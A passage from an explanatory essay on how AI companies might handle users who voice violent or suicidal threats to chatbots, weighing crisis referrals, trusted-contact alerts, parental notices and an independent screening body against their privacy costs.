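The same flexibility would be useful to AI companies. The Brazilian farmer wrote that he was thinking of shooting at police officers so that they would kill him. Sending armed officers to such a person's door could lead to the death he wants. In a case like that, a company should at least tell the police what the person has written about them, so that they can plan how to approach him.

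The mildest step is to direct the user to help. OpenAI says ChatGPT shows local crisis services, encourages people to contact professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. The user loses almost no privacy, because the company tells nobody, but this step works only if the user acts on the advice. Repeated advice to seek professional help did not stop the Tumbler Ridge attacker. One failure does not show that the advice never works, but OpenAI has not published how many people follow it or what happens to them.

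**Trusted contacts.** In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let an adult user name someone to be notified when the user may need support. The user agrees in advance, so this is much less intrusive than a report to the police. A friend can also phone or visit, and can usually stay longer than a police officer could.

OpenAI designed the feature for people in distress, though, and someone planning an attack has little reason to sign up. It could still reach a few of these people, since many mass shooters had been suicidal before they attacked. The worst outcome would be notifying the intended victim, such as a partner the user named before a breakup, without warning them that they were in danger. Before sending anything, a company would need to check whether the contact was the target and, if so, replace the neutral message with an explicit warning. No results from the feature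 seem to be available yet.

**Notices to parents.** Parents can do more than most friends can, such as locking away a gun, calling a doctor and watching their child from day to day. Young attackers are also the most likely to reveal their plans, according to the study of mass shootings. Parents with linked accounts do not see their teenager's conversations, and OpenAI says it gives them only the information they need to support the child's safety. This limits the loss of privacy, but a teenager may still lose the one place where they felt able to talk.

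There is little good evidence that the notices work, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers never triggered one. The notices also reach only families who have linked their accounts, and notifying a parent may be unsafe. An abusive father should not learn what his daughter has told ChatGPT about him, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her own mother. A company that notifies parents needs another contact for such cases, which may have to be a child protection service.

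Companies could report threats to an independent screening body instead of straight to the police. Its clinicians and professional threat assessors would decide whether to close the case, arrange a visit from a mental health team or call the police. All companies would then face the same threshold, and Anthropic would no longer judge threats against itself. The screening body might also notice when two companies reported the same person.

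In the example with 27 reports, suppose such a body cleared 15 of the 20 harmless people and kept six of the seven planners. The police would then receive 11 reports, more than half of them about real planners, instead of about a quarter. But the body would miss one planner and delay the other reports. The farmer was arrested three days after the ministry's alert and one day before his alleged deadline, so even a two-day queue might have been too long. Urgent cases would need to bypass the queue.

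No clearing house appears to handle violent threats made in chatbot conversations yet. The closest model is the one behind the CyberTipline, which has had serious trouble with the number of reports and with reports that lack detail. Some US courts also treat it as part of the government, a legal problem that a similar body for chatbot threats could face.

The loss of privacy could be considerable. The organisation would collect, from every major AI company, the names and most alarming thoughts of people who had committed no crime. A thief or a future government could do great harm with that file. The organisation could reduce the danger by receiving cases without names, asking for an identity only once it had decided that someone should act, and deleting the other cases within weeks. But deletion would make it harder to notice a person who comes back a year later.
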